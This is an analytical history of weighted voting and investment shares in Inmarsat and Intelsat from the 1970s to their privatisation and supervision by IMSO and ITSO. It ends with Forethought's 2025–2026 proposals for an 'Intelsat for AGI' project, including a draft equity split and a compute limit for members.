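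If a Norwegian tanker calls an office in Stockholm through an American ground station and Inmarsat charges $10, Norway and Sweden are each credited with $5 of use. The United States gets no credit, although it would get all $10 if Inmarsat assigned use to the ground station's owner.

The effect on votes is clearer over a whole year. In this invented example, Inmarsat charges $100 million for calls between ships and land.

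| | Charges for calls with its ships | Charges for calls with its territory | Share if only the land end counts | Share under Inmarsat's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | $20 million | $4 million | 4 per cent | 12 per cent |
| United States | $10 million | $40 million | 40 per cent | 25 per cent |

Norway's share triples because its fleet is large for its population. The United States loses more than a third of its share because many calls end there but relatively few ships sail under its flag.

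The same rule would have given a very large share, and a very large bill, to countries that register ships for foreign owners. Liberia headed IMCO's list of countries with large ships, but few of those ships' calls began or ended on its territory. The Operating Agreement therefore made an exception for any Signatory whose ship traffic was more than twenty times its land traffic. Such a Signatory could ask to be credited with only twice its land traffic, or to have an investment share of 0.1 per cent if that was higher. For example, a Signatory credited with $6 million of use for its ships and $100,000 for its territory could reduce its total from $6.1 million to $200,000. Liberia's initial share was 0.10 per cent.

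A Signatory had to apply for the exception, so it could instead pay for the full share and keep the votes. If it applied, Inmarsat offered the unclaimed share to members that wanted more, then divided the rest among all members.

Inmarsat also limited how quickly investment shares could change. No single recalculation could cut a Signatory's share by more than half, or raise it by more than half of its initial share. A Signatory with 10 per cent that lost nearly all its traffic would still have at least 5 per cent for the next year. As in Intelsat, the minimum share was 0.05 per cent.

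### Twenty-two seats and a double majority

Under the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)*, the Council had 22 representatives. Eighteen seats went to the Signatories, or groups of Signatories, with the largest investment shares. The Assembly, where each state had one vote, elected the other four regardless of investment. These four seats were meant to ensure fair geographical representation, with regard for developing countries. Each elected member could also represent any Signatory in its area that agreed and was not otherwise represented on the Council.

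The treaty applied geography only to the Council's four elected seats, although *SPS International Agreements*, a summary from the Space Studies Institute, describes Council membership as based on "equal geographical representation".

A representative's vote equalled the investment shares behind it. An elected member from a country with the minimum share had very little weight, but it counted in full as one representative, which mattered because a substantive decision had to pass two tests. It needed a majority of all the representatives on the Council, and that majority had to hold at least two thirds of the total voting participation. (The Space Studies Institute's summary mentions only a majority of those present and voting, but under the treaty an absence counted against a proposal.)

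Unlike Intelsat's Board, the Council could not pass a proposal by head count alone. Any group with more than a third of the votes could block a decision permanently, and so could any eleven of the Council's 22 representatives, however little they had invested.

Under the 1976 shares, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could together block a proposal, but no two members could. The Soviet Union could not veto Western plans, because the twelve largest other members (the United States, ten of its allies and Sweden) had more than 72 per cent of the listed shares and enough representatives for a majority.

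By the mid-1980s the United States held a 23 per cent share and the Soviet Union 14 per cent, according to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*. Neither country could block a decision alone, but their combined 37 per cent was enough to block any decision. These shares may not reflect use, because the first calculation based on traffic could not have come before 1984. Both countries may have taken up investment that others declined, or gained share when listed countries did not join.

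### Kuwait, Poland and the last seat

On the 1976 list, seventeen members had more than 1.48 per cent, which left one of the eighteen investment seats. The negotiators gave Kuwait and Poland exactly 1.48 per cent each. The Convention let all tied members sit even if that took the Council above 22 representatives, so both countries could have a seat and the Council would have 23.

An editorial note to *International Conference on the Establishment of an International Maritime Satellite Organization* (1976) describes this as a compromise and gives its weakness: it would fail if other signatories combined their shares to exceed 1.48 per cent. (The note places the seat rule in the Operating Agreement, but it is in Article 13 of the Convention.)

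Argentina, Belgium and Finland had 0.75 per cent each, so any two of them could have formed a group with 1.50 per cent and taken the last seat from both Kuwait and Poland. Poland could also have pushed Kuwait out by joining with East Germany, which had 0.74 per cent. The arrangement therefore depended on members choosing not to form such groups, as well as on the size of their shares.

The list also shows that the first shares were partly political. Two countries are unlikely to have had the same expected traffic to the hundredth of a percentage point, and a small adjustment was enough to give both an oil exporter and a Soviet ally a seat. The negotiators revised the list at the final session in September 1976. The shares added up to more than 100 per cent, perhaps because the negotiators raised some without lowering others.

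### The 25 per cent limit

According to the Space Studies Institute's summary, the negotiators had agreed on most of the treaty by the end of February 1976 but left voting rights for the September session.

The Convention generally limited one Signatory to 25 per cent of the votes. A Signatory whose use entitled it to more could offer the excess investment to other Signatories, or keep the investment and give up the extra votes. Intelsat's Signatories had no such choice under its 40 per cent cap. The table shows the outcomes for a Signatory entitled to 31 per cent.

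| What happens to the 6 points above the limit | Investment | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member offers them and others take all 6 | 25 | 25 |
| The member offers them and others take only 4 | 27 | 27 |
| The member offers them and nobody takes any | 31 | 31 |
| The member keeps them | 31 | 25 |

If the member kept its excess investment, the other 21 representatives divided the 6 votes equally, getting about 0.29 each. If Signatories asked for more investment than was on offer and could not agree how to divide it, the Council divided it in proportion to their requests. No Signatory could use the procedure to rise above 25 per cent.

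The limit of a quarter of the votes could therefore fail if a large user offered its excess investment share to the other members and they did not want to buy it. This protected a dominant member from having to finance the system for partners who wanted votes without sharing the costs. The United States, at 23 per cent, was still below the limit in the mid-1980s, so the rule did not yet affect it.

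### Why the Soviet Union accepted weighted votes

The Soviet Union had attacked weighted voting for years. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified intelligence memorandum, lists the three main Soviet objections to Intelsat. The Soviet Union would have received only 0.5 per cent of the votes under the 1964 rules. It saw the goal of a single global system as hostile to its own satellites. It also objected that only members of the International Telecommunication Union could join, which excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and the People's Republic of China.

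Inmarsat went a long way towards meeting all three. The Soviet share was 11 per cent, about two thirds of the American one. A member that planned its own maritime satellites had to notify Inmarsat, which could respond only with non-binding recommendations. This duty did not apply to national security systems or existing ones. Any state could join, and Byelorussia became a separate Party with its own vote in the Assembly.

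The first of these changes probably mattered most. In Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite network founded in 1971, every member had one vote. But the CIA pointed out that only the Soviet Union had the rockets and spacecraft, so it would make the important decisions anyway. Equal votes therefore took little power from it. The CIA also thought that by 1972 the remaining obstacle to Soviet membership of Intelsat was excessive American power. The Soviet Union's later choices fit this view. It joined Inmarsat, where votes were weighted and its fleet earned it a large share, and stayed out of Intelsat. *Soviet Space Cooperation* records that a 1985 memorandum gave it only a customer's rights in Intelsat, without ownership.

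American negotiators wanted the Council, where votes depended on investment, to run the organisation. In May 1975 their representative objected that giving the Assembly full power over broad policy "would introduce considerable uncertainty". Egypt's delegate warned against creating "a rich man's club". The final treaty let the Assembly elect four Council members, vote on amendments and make recommendations on general policy, while the Council controlled satellites, contracts, charges and budgets. The Council needed the Assembly's permission only for extra facilities designed mainly for distress, safety or position-finding.

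The United States also kept COMSAT as its Signatory, but the Convention made governments more responsible for their companies than Intelsat's treaty had. A state had to give its Signatory appropriate guidance and instructions, and ensure that the Signatory did not violate the state's treaty obligations. The state was still not liable for its Signatory's debts. This was a workable compromise between the United States, which used a private company, and the Soviet Union, where the state ran everything. Both countries had sat on an eleven-member working group in 1975, along with Bulgaria and eight American allies and neutral countries.

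### Rivalry over rockets

There is little public evidence of how individual Council votes went, so it is hard to tell whether the two powers regularly opposed each other. The Soviet Union did take part in Inmarsat's work, completing a ground station for it at Odessa in 1983. The clearest competition was over who would launch the satellites.

In 1981 and 1983, the Soviet Union offered Inmarsat its Proton rocket. The price was about $24 million, compared with $28 million for the American competitor and $30 million for the French one, according to Downing. If a launch failed, the Soviet Union would provide another at half price. Inmarsat put Proton on its list of candidates, according to the CIA (1983).

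The CIA believed that money was only part of the motive. Soviet technicians attached satellites to their rockets inside a building, where they might be able to inspect Western electronics. The United States therefore had a security reason to resist the cheapest bid, even though the Convention, like Intelsat's treaty, required open tenders.

Inmarsat signed a contract for a Proton launch only in April 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the price was $36 million, while similar Western launches normally cost at least $60 million. The American-built satellite had to travel to the launch site in Kazakhstan, so the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan drew up the *Tech Safeguards Agreement* (1994) to prevent unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology at every stage of the launch, including transport.

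The delay does not prove that the Council rejected Proton for political reasons, since the rocket was also new to the commercial market. But the safeguards agreement shows that the United States had a source of control outside the Council. The American government could refuse to let an American satellite leave the country, whichever rocket a Council majority chose.

### Aircraft and land vehicles

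Amendments adopted in October 1985 extended Inmarsat's service to aircraft. They entered into force on 13 October 1989, according to i-law's *Operating Agreement of the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976). This four-year delay was possible because Inmarsat's amendments, unlike Intelsat's, had no deadline. They needed acceptance by two thirds of the member states, together representing two thirds of the investment shares. Members with more than a third of the investment could therefore block a change, even if every other state accepted it.

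The amended formula still split the credit for each call in half, but the ship's half became a "ship or aircraft part". If a Japanese airliner called an office in France, Japan and France each received half. Countries with large airlines could now gain votes in the same way as countries with large merchant fleets.

The later *Amendments to the Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* replaced this with a "mobile earth station part" that also covered equipment on land. The country under whose authority the equipment operated received the credit for that half. If a Canadian lorry called its depot in Canada, Canada received both halves. A country could therefore earn votes from calls made entirely within its own borders, which Intelsat's rules normally prevented. As land traffic grew, the original advantage of shipping nations would shrink, although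 the credit was still split fifty-fifty.

### A company and its supervisor

Inmarsat changed its name to the International Mobile Satellite Organization in 1994 to reflect its wider service. By then its structure was causing trouble. Its Signatories bought satellite capacity from Inmarsat at cost and competed with one another to sell services, so the Council that set prices and approved new satellites consisted largely of rivals.

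In March 1996 the Assembly announced that Inmarsat needed structural changes to remain commercially successful. Gregson (1996) reports in *Inmarsat Considers Changes to Allow It to Be Better Competitor* that the Assembly asked the Council to consider voluntary investment and more than one investor per country. Both ideas would have weakened the link between use and ownership, since a user would no longer have to invest. In 1997 Gleason, an official at the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, testified that the American government was pressing for a restructuring that would promote competition.

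The member governments agreed in 1998 to turn the business into a company from April 1999, and the Council and its weighted votes came to an end. Inmarsat Ltd took over the commercial activities under British law, and its privatisation was complete by the end of 2003, according to the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* from IMO (formerly IMCO).

Governments still needed to supervise the company because ships in some sea areas had to carry Inmarsat equipment for distress calls. The treaty organisation therefore survived as a small body, now abbreviated to IMSO, to make sure that the company met its public-service obligations. In March 1999 it had 86 member states, according to *International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO)*. The space lawyer Francis Lyall (2004) still had doubts about the privatisation of Inmarsat and Intelsat, even with supervisory bodies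 meant to protect the public interest.

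## How the American share fell and the voting system ended, 1973 to 2001

The American share of Intelsat fell from about 40 per cent when the permanent treaty took effect in 1973 to 19 per cent in 1996, and then rose a little. In July 2001 Intelsat became a company, which ended weighted voting on the Board of Governors. By then the United States had another way to influence Intelsat, because it could let competitors into the American market and keep Intelsat from selling there directly.

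### The figures

The best figures for the 1990s come from COMSAT, the American Signatory. Its annual report to American securities regulators, *Form 10-K* (1994), gives its investment share for three successive years, and its *Form 10-K/A* (1995) gives the share for the end of 1994. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, put the share at 19 per cent in *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). The membership figure for 1999 comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's report on a privatisation bill, *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999).

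The table also shows Britain, which had the second-largest quota in 1964.

| Date | American share, per cent | British share, per cent | Members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 1964 | 61.0 | 8.4 | 19 founders |
| Late 1968 | About 53 | 7.32 | 68 |
| February 1973 | About 40 (COMSAT's forecast) | – | 83 |
| March 1988 | – | 13.71 | – |
| March 1992 | 21.9 | – | – |
| March 1993 | 21.8 | – | – |
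| March 1994 | 20.2 | – | 131 |
| December 1994 | 20.1 | – | – |
| 1996 | 19 | – | 139 |
| 1999 | 20 | – | 143 |
| After July 2001 | 24 (as a shareholder) | – | – |

The date of the rise to 20 per cent is an inference. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* describes an increase of about two points in a year, which must have come after the 1996 figure. COMSAT (1999) told investors that its ownership had increased, so the rise most likely came in March 1999. The last figure is the stake SpaceNews reported for Lockheed Martin, the aerospace company that had bought COMSAT.

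### Three causes of the decline

Before 1973, new members reduced the American quota from 61 per cent to about 53, and the change from fixed quotas to measured use then reduced it to about 40. After that, new members had little effect. Membership rose by 56 between December 1972 and 1996, but most of the newcomers were small countries with little traffic. A few were large users, such as China, which had its own representation on the Board by the late 1980s. If all 56 had held the minimum share of 0.05 per cent, their combined share would have been 2.8 per cent, and the American share would have fallen from 40 per cent to 38.9. Newcomers would have needed 52.5 per cent of Intelsat to reduce it to 19.

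Faster growth elsewhere can explain much more of the fall. The American share would have fallen from 40 per cent in 1973 to 20.2 per cent in 1994 if everyone else's charges had grown about 4.7 per cent a year faster than COMSAT's. That is a modest gap for a period in which many countries were making their first satellite calls. Britain's share nearly doubled between 1968 and 1988, although part of it came from Hong Kong, whose satellite operator took part through the British Signatory. Some of the growth was in domestic use, which earned no votes, so the American share of the votes may have fallen less than its share of the investment.

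The third cause was traffic that left Intelsat for cables or rival satellites. Intelsat charged for each end of a telephone circuit, so a call between New York and Paris counted towards both the American and the French shares. Suppose American use is 30 units out of 100, and calls between the United States and Europe worth 10 units at each end move to a cable. American use falls to 20 units out of 80, or 25 per cent. The European partners also lose 10 units, but the American share falls because the lost calls made up a third of American use and only a seventh of everyone else's.

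American regulators limited this loss for a time. In 1971 the FCC had told AT&T to keep its use of cables and satellites across the Atlantic roughly equal, partly to help Intelsat grow. It dropped the policy in 1988, the year of the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable. COMSAT's share of the American market for international telephone service fell from about 34 per cent in 1987 and 1988 to about 25 per cent by 1996, according to COMSAT's own figures in the GAO report.

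Growth abroad therefore probably explains most of the decline up to 1988, and cables matter more after that. But other members were losing satellite traffic to cables too, as the number of countries with fibre-optic connections rose from 37 in 1988 to nearly 100 by 1996. COMSAT also cut its prices and signed the American carriers to long contracts, which by early 1994 covered more than 95 per cent of the eligible telephone circuits. By 1999 it was reporting strong demand for Internet and other data links.

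COMSAT's accounts show that it received $19.8 million in 1992, $16.4 million in 1993 and $13.5 million in 1994 for the decrease in its Intelsat ownership. These sums do not closely match the changes in its March share, which fell by only a tenth of a percentage point between 1992 and 1993, so they probably include other adjustments made during the year.

### Losing a third of the votes

The United States lost its formal veto in 1973, but it could still block a proposal with any three allies as long as it held more than a third of the voting weight.

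The United States lost this position some time between 1973 and 1992. If its share fell steadily between the known figures, it would have dropped below a third around 1979. The real date may well have been earlier, because many members had only just begun to use the satellites in 1973 and their traffic had a lot of room to grow.

After that, COMSAT needed allies with substantial traffic. To block a proposal, it still needed at least three partners, and together they had to hold more than 11.4 per cent of the votes in March 1992 and more than 14.3 per cent in 1996. Britain and two middle-sized members would probably have been enough, but three regional groups of very small countries no longer were.

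(These figures treat the investment share as the voting share, as GAO does when it credits COMSAT with 19 per cent of each. In 1996 the Governors represented only 116 of the 139 Signatories, and unrepresented shares did not count, so COMSAT's real weight was probably a little above 19 per cent.)

It is less clear how much the voting weights mattered in practice. All of Intelsat's decision-making bodies aimed for consensus, and COMSAT complained that this made the organisation slow. A member with a fifth of the votes and no veto could still delay a decision by continuing to object. The weights would have mattered most when members lost patience with seeking consensus, because they determined who could be outvoted.

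American influence did not fall in proportion to the American vote. In the early 1990s Intelsat repeatedly relaxed its objections to rival satellites, and a State Department official told GAO that American pressure had brought this about. At the time, COMSAT had about a fifth of the votes on the Board, and the United States had one of more than 130 votes in the Assembly of Parties.

### The amendments of 1995 and 1996

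As the organisation grew, its Signatories changed the limits on both the smallest and largest investment shares. In 1995 they approved a cap on each Signatory's investment share at 150 per cent of its share of use, which limited how much influence a member could buy. With 19 per cent of the use, COMSAT could have held at most 28.5 per cent of the investment, even if other members declined part of their shares. It would have needed more than 22.2 per cent of the use to hold over a third of the investment again.

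The 1996 amendment would make it easier to change the minimum share of 0.05 per cent, whose price had become a burden for the smallest investors. COMSAT put the owners' equity in Intelsat at about $1,687 million at the end of 1993, so the minimum share was worth about $840,000. A country that made almost no satellite calls might reasonably have preferred to spend that money on a ground station.

A lower minimum investment would have let poor members invest less without losing much influence, because each had almost no voting weight and the regional seats did not depend on investment.

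### Does the threat of leaving redistribute votes?

Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), which includes Intelsat as a case, argues that whether an international organisation adjusts to changes in power depends on the field in which it works. If members can easily get the same service elsewhere, those that feel underrepresented can threaten to leave, and the dominant members have to offer them a better deal. If there is no good substitute, the threat is not credible and the old distribution of votes survives.

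Lipscy contrasts development aid with financial rescue. Many governments, banks and charities can give aid, so a country that dislikes one lender can turn to another. A country in a financial crisis needs a lot of money quickly from a body that can monitor the whole financial system, which favours a single institution. *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) tests his theory on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which have much in common but work in these two fields.

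Intelsat's early history fits the theory fairly well. In 1964 the Europeans could not build a rival system, and they accepted an American majority. By 1971 they were closer to having satellites and rockets of their own, and the Americans lost their majority. But American officials thought the danger of rival systems was more theoretical than real, and they worried at least as much about countries that had not yet joined. The hope of attracting new members is also a kind of outside option, but it gives the advantage to non-members rather than to dissatisfied members.

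The years after 1973 fit the theory less well. Forethought notes that Intelsat kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. Members had few alternatives, yet their voting shares changed every year because the treaty adjusted them automatically. Lipscy's argument can help explain why members adopted this rule, but once it was in place, no member needed to make threats to get the shares changed.

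The rule also took votes away from members that moved traffic to competitors. Suppose a member accounts for 20 of 100 units of Intelsat traffic and moves half of its traffic to a rival satellite. It now has 10 of the remaining 90 units, so its share of the votes falls from 20 to 11.1 per cent. But its threat to move the rest has become more believable, so in a bargain of the kind Lipscy describes, it should gain influence.

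The American experience after 1984 resembles this example. The United States had fewer votes than before but more ways of doing without Intelsat, and it still obtained large changes. This supports Lipscy's view that alternatives give a member power, and suggests that votes can be a poor measure of that power. When competition became severe in the 1990s, the members gave up the voting system altogether rather than dividing the votes differently.

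### Washington lets in competitors

In 1983 several American companies applied to the FCC to launch satellites that would compete with Intelsat. President Reagan decided in 1984 that separate systems were "required in the national interest", and the FCC began to authorise them in 1985.

The decision barred the new companies from connecting to the public telephone network, which ruled out ordinary international calls, and required them to consult Intelsat first. The treaty made Intelsat's findings on economic harm only advisory, but the FCC made its licences depend on a favourable finding. An FCC official told GAO that the ban on telephone service was thought necessary to get Intelsat's approval, since Intelsat was opposing competition.

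Intelsat and the FCC loosened these protections in stages. In November 1992 Intelsat agreed to presume that a rival satellite caused it no economic harm if it carried no more than 1,250 public telephone circuits, however much traffic it carried outside the public network. Intelsat's members also planned to abolish the economic test between 1996 and 1998. As Intelsat relaxed its objections, the FCC relaxed its own limits and aimed to remove the last of them by January 1997.

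The competitors began with the services they were allowed to offer, mainly television and private company networks. PanAmSat, the most successful, had four satellites in 1996, when Intelsat had 24. By June 1999 each had 19. PanAmSat had grown largely by combining with the domestic fleet of its new owner, Hughes, while Intelsat had transferred some of its satellites to a new company.

Intelsat could still use consultation against competitors. In one case it objected that an American company, Columbia Communications, would cause unacceptable technical interference by operating past an agreed deadline. FCC officials said that Intelsat had counted the revenue it expected from the orbital position in its technical finding. In May 1996 the FCC let Columbia continue temporarily because it was concerned that Intelsat had put its commercial interest first.

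### Cables and the single price

Cables hurt Intelsat's main business, telephone calls, more than rival satellites did. Satellite calls had a delay of about half a second and sometimes an echo. Fibre-optic cables had neither problem, and on busy routes they became very cheap per call. Intelsat's telephone business was still growing in 1996, but its share of international traffic was falling considerably.

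Intelsat's obligation to treat all users alike made competition harder to resist. Imagine that it carries 90 units of traffic on busy routes, at a cost of $1 each, and 10 units on remote routes, at $4 each. A uniform price of $1.30 covers the total cost of $130. Then a cable operator offers service on the busy routes at $1.10 per unit. If Intelsat matches that price everywhere, it loses $20. If it keeps its price, it risks losing the busy routes and having to serve the remote ones with hardly any income.

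Intelsat could vary its prices somewhat by offering lower rates for large purchases and long contracts, as long as these were open to everyone. But Forethought considers the single price one of the main reasons rich countries stopped supporting the organisation. Under the single price, competition on rich countries' routes also lowered prices in poor countries, where an ordinary company would have charged much more. Forethought's other main reason is the end of the Cold War, which made the US government less interested in winning over developing countries with cheap telephone service.

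By 1998 COMSAT faced enough competition that the FCC stopped treating it as dominant in markets that produced about 85 per cent of its Intelsat revenue, according to the FCC's *Commission Declares Comsat Non-Dominant in Competitive Markets* (1998). The remaining markets presumably included many places that cables had not reached.

### Owners, customers and gatekeepers

Most Signatories owned part of Intelsat, bought its capacity and resold that capacity to the public. Many also decided whether others could sell satellite service in their country. FCC data in the GAO report show that 71 per cent of the Signatories were also the national regulators of matters such as licences and radio frequencies.

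A regulator of this kind had good reasons to keep rivals out, because it earned money from both its Intelsat investment and its ground stations. In the early 1990s Intelsat aimed to keep the return on investment at 16 to 18 per cent before tax. Rival operators told GAO that some countries licensed ground stations only if they worked with Intelsat, charged very high fees for the small dishes that rivals used, or refused to connect those dishes to the telephone network. According to an analysis described in GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), Signatories generally added large markups when they resold Intelsat's service.

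Many foreign Signatories also owned shares in the cables, as did COMSAT's three largest customers, AT&T, MCI and Sprint. When a foreign telephone monopoly moved calls from satellite to cable, it lost some of its votes in Intelsat but kept its customers. New cables did not necessarily make calls cheap, because the company at each end might be the same monopoly as before.

Intelsat's treaty gave it further advantages. The American government forwarded its requests for orbital positions in a day or two, while the first two American competitors had waited an average of more than five years for their licenses. Intelsat also paid no tax on its earnings and was immune from lawsuits. PanAmSat's predecessors sued COMSAT in 1989 for anticompetitive conduct, and the courts held that COMSAT shared this immunity when it acted as a Signatory. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in September 1996 for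 lack of evidence.

COMSAT denied that any of this amounted to an unfair advantage. It pointed to the success of the new satellite companies and cables, and to Intelsat's duty to serve every country. It also said that the need for consensus slowed decisions. Its competitors replied that Intelsat could move quickly when it wanted to. According to a 1996 press report, Intelsat expected to order a new television satellite for Asia in three months instead of the usual six to twelve, which supported their claim. Both sides had an interest in their version. They agreed, though, that the existing structure was a poor way to run a business in a competitive market, and by 1997 the American government was telling Congress that the satellite organisations themselves saw cables and new satellites as a threat to their future (Gleason).

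### New Skies

In February 1996 COMSAT and the American government proposed to divide Intelsat's satellites almost evenly between the existing treaty organisation and a new company. COMSAT's *Form 8-K* (1996) sets out the plan. Intelsat would own all of the new company at first, sell 60 per cent to outside investors within a year and another 20 per cent over the next two years, and distribute the rest to its own investors. The treaty organisation would keep the basic telephone service.

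The 20 per cent limit was meant to weaken telephone administrations' motive to favour the new company, because an administration that owned a large part of it would have had the same reason to favour it as it had to favour Intelsat. A group of American satellite firms wanted two new companies instead of one, and some said they would prefer no reform to a reform that created a strong new competitor while leaving foreign markets closed.

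COMSAT's investment gave it no extra weight in this decision. The plan needed votes from two thirds of the governments in the Assembly, or about 91 of the 136 members if all of them voted. Developing countries were the most reluctant. Many doubted that private companies would serve them at reasonable rates, although a Treasury official observed that no private company had ever refused service to any country.

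The members settled on a smaller change, and in 1998 Intelsat transferred several satellites to a Dutch company, later called New Skies. According to SpaceDaily, the plan was for the Signatories to be its main shareholders at first, for Intelsat to put its 10 per cent in a non-voting trust, and for the company to sell shares to the public in 1999. For a time, then, New Skies belonged mostly to these gatekeepers, an arrangement GAO had warned about in 1996.

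### The ORBIT Act and privatisation

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Communications Satellite Competition and Privatization Act of 1998* (1998) went further than a spin-off and aimed at "fully privatizing" both Intelsat and Inmarsat. The Senate's version, introduced in February 1999, acknowledged that the United States could influence Intelsat but not control it, so it used access to the American market as an incentive. Under the bill, Intelsat would not be able to sell directly to American customers until it had privatized on terms that favoured competition, with a deadline of 1 January 2002.

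The Senate bill required the United States to withdraw if Intelsat missed the deadline or failed the conditions. Withdrawal would also have hurt COMSAT, which would have received only the book value of its investment. The Congressional Budget Office judged that to be less than the market value. Every year since 1973, members whose shares fell had also been paid only book value, which gave owners a reason to want a company whose shares they could sell at a market price.

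A version of the bill, known as the ORBIT Act, became law on 17 March 2000. It barred the FCC from authorising certain additional Intelsat services until privatisation met the Act's criteria, and directed the FCC to find ways for American customers to deal with Intelsat without going through COMSAT (FCC 2003).

The Act affected the timing and terms of privatisation more than the outcome. The Congressional Budget Office had noted in June 1999 that most observers expected Intelsat to be privatised by 2002. In the 1960s the foreign Signatories were mostly government departments, but by 1999 Signatories that were wholly or partly private, or committed to becoming so, owned a majority of Intelsat. They had less use for a treaty organisation that could not easily raise money from outsiders or choose its markets.

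The Board kept its old form until 18 July 2001, when the business passed to a company. A few weeks earlier, it had 27 Governors, one of whom represented Brazil, Portugal and Uruguay together, and it elected a chairman from the British company Cable and Wireless (Intelsat). After the change, owners held shares in the company instead of investment shares, and their stakes no longer changed with their telephone traffic. Lockheed Martin could therefore keep its 24 per cent even when it arranged to sell the COMSAT business that dealt with Intelsat's American customers.

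### What ITSO can still decide

As with Inmarsat, a small treaty organisation, now abbreviated to ITSO, survived to supervise the company. Its member states have equal votes in an Assembly of Parties. Its 2001 contract with Intelsat, the Public Services Agreement, requires the company to maintain worldwide coverage and connections, give users access without discrimination, and protect countries that depend on its satellites.

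ITSO's main leverage is what it calls the Parties' Common Heritage, meaning the orbital positions and radio frequencies that governments obtained for Intelsat before privatisation. In 2007 the Assembly adopted a treaty amendment to stop these from passing to an operator with no public obligations. If the company gives up the frequencies, uses them in ways the treaty does not allow, or declares bankruptcy, national regulators may license them only to operators that have signed a public services agreement with ITSO. Approval by the required two thirds of member states took almost ten years, and the amendment came into force in January 2017.

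SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, completed its purchase of Intelsat in July 2025. The companies had expected combined revenue of €3.8 billion a year, according to the announcement reproduced by ITSO (2026). The amendment's three events do not include a change of ownership, so the sale alone gave ITSO no new decision to make. But ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (C)(II)* (2018) interprets giving up frequencies to include selling or transferring them. If SES transferred some of the old orbital positions to another operator, that operator would need an agreement with ITSO. The FCC has also undertaken not to treat any company as Intelsat's successor for licensing unless it accepts the public obligations.

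The Assembly can still propose amendments to the treaty and, if the company consents, change the Public Services Agreement. It can also decide whether the company is misusing the frequencies and how to respond. These decisions need two thirds of the states present and voting, and the size of a country's traffic no longer matters. In 2018 the Director General asked the Assembly for authority to sign agreements with new operators in the simplest cases, because calling a special meeting of all the members could take too long. Neither the Assembly nor the Director General has any say in which satellites SES buys, what it charges commercial customers or who sits on its board.

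Even ITSO's remaining powers depend on national regulators and on money. In January 2017 the American authorities asked to cancel the frequencies at one of the old orbital positions over the Pacific, four days before the amendment would have taken effect. In May 2025, shortly before the sale to SES, ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) advised a working group on how the organisation could secure "minimum funding levels".

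## Proposals to run an AGI project on the Intelsat model, 2025 and 2026

Writers who want to copy Intelsat for AI mostly have in mind the Intelsat of 1964, when the United States had a majority and negotiated with a small group of allies. Forethought argued for this model in a March 2025 report. In January 2026 it published a draft treaty for a project called "Intelsat for AGI", which would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity. The draft's voting rule has a gap that could leave the allies without a say in major decisions.

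### The case from early Intelsat

In the 2025 report, AGI means AI that matches the best human experts at nearly all economically valuable mental work. The report's two main claims about Intelsat are that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology, and that both the leading country and its allies can do better this way than if the leader acts alone.

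The first claim is well supported. Intelsat covered the globe within five years of its founding, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. Forethought also counts the worldwide influence of American media among the results, but this is weaker evidence because American films and music would have spread without Intelsat. The evidence for the second claim is that the United States chose a shared system when it could have built its own. That choice shows what American officials expected to gain, but not whether they gained it.

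Forethought recommends three features of early Intelsat, including weighted voting with special majorities. This voting system let the United States control ordinary business but required it to find allies for important decisions.

Forethought suggests that an AGI project start with a small group of founders, as Intelsat did. The founders would have full access to the technology, and other countries would be offered a more limited membership later. Within a month of the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, American officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations. They feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that poorer countries would demand one vote each. Intelsat was established two years later. For AGI, a small group would also make it easier to share sensitive technology under export controls.

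The last feature is an interim agreement, in which the leading country controls the early decisions and promises to renegotiate later. This bargain suits a leader that expects its advantage to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that American officials have less reason to offer it if they expect their lead in AI to grow.

The report also argues that founding a joint project is a chance to steer a technology. The American government used Intelsat to get satellites in a 24-hour orbit instead of AT&T's medium-altitude network. An AI project could similarly pay for beneficial uses and prohibit dangerous ones.

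The 2025 report left membership, voting shares, the division of profits and enforcement for later work. It also left open how to stop dangerous technology from spreading. One reader thought this problem alone could make the idea fail, since a secret shared among several governments is hard to keep. Forethought's researchers replied that some spread would be useful because it prevents a concentration of power. They also proposed strict security rules for contractors, and noted that members of a joint project would have less reason to build and release their own models. Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, so the AI project would have to depart from the Intelsat model on this point.

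### The draft treaty

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run everything else. The draft defines AGI more strictly than the 2025 report did, because it also requires the system to do the work more cheaply than people.

The nine founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", and perhaps get equity at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories.

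| Holder | Equity, per cent | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23 | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's permission and has not attacked a member. Half of the 10 per cent would go to these countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

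Members accept the same computing limit. They may train larger models outside the project only with its approval, and only if inspectors can verify that the models will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

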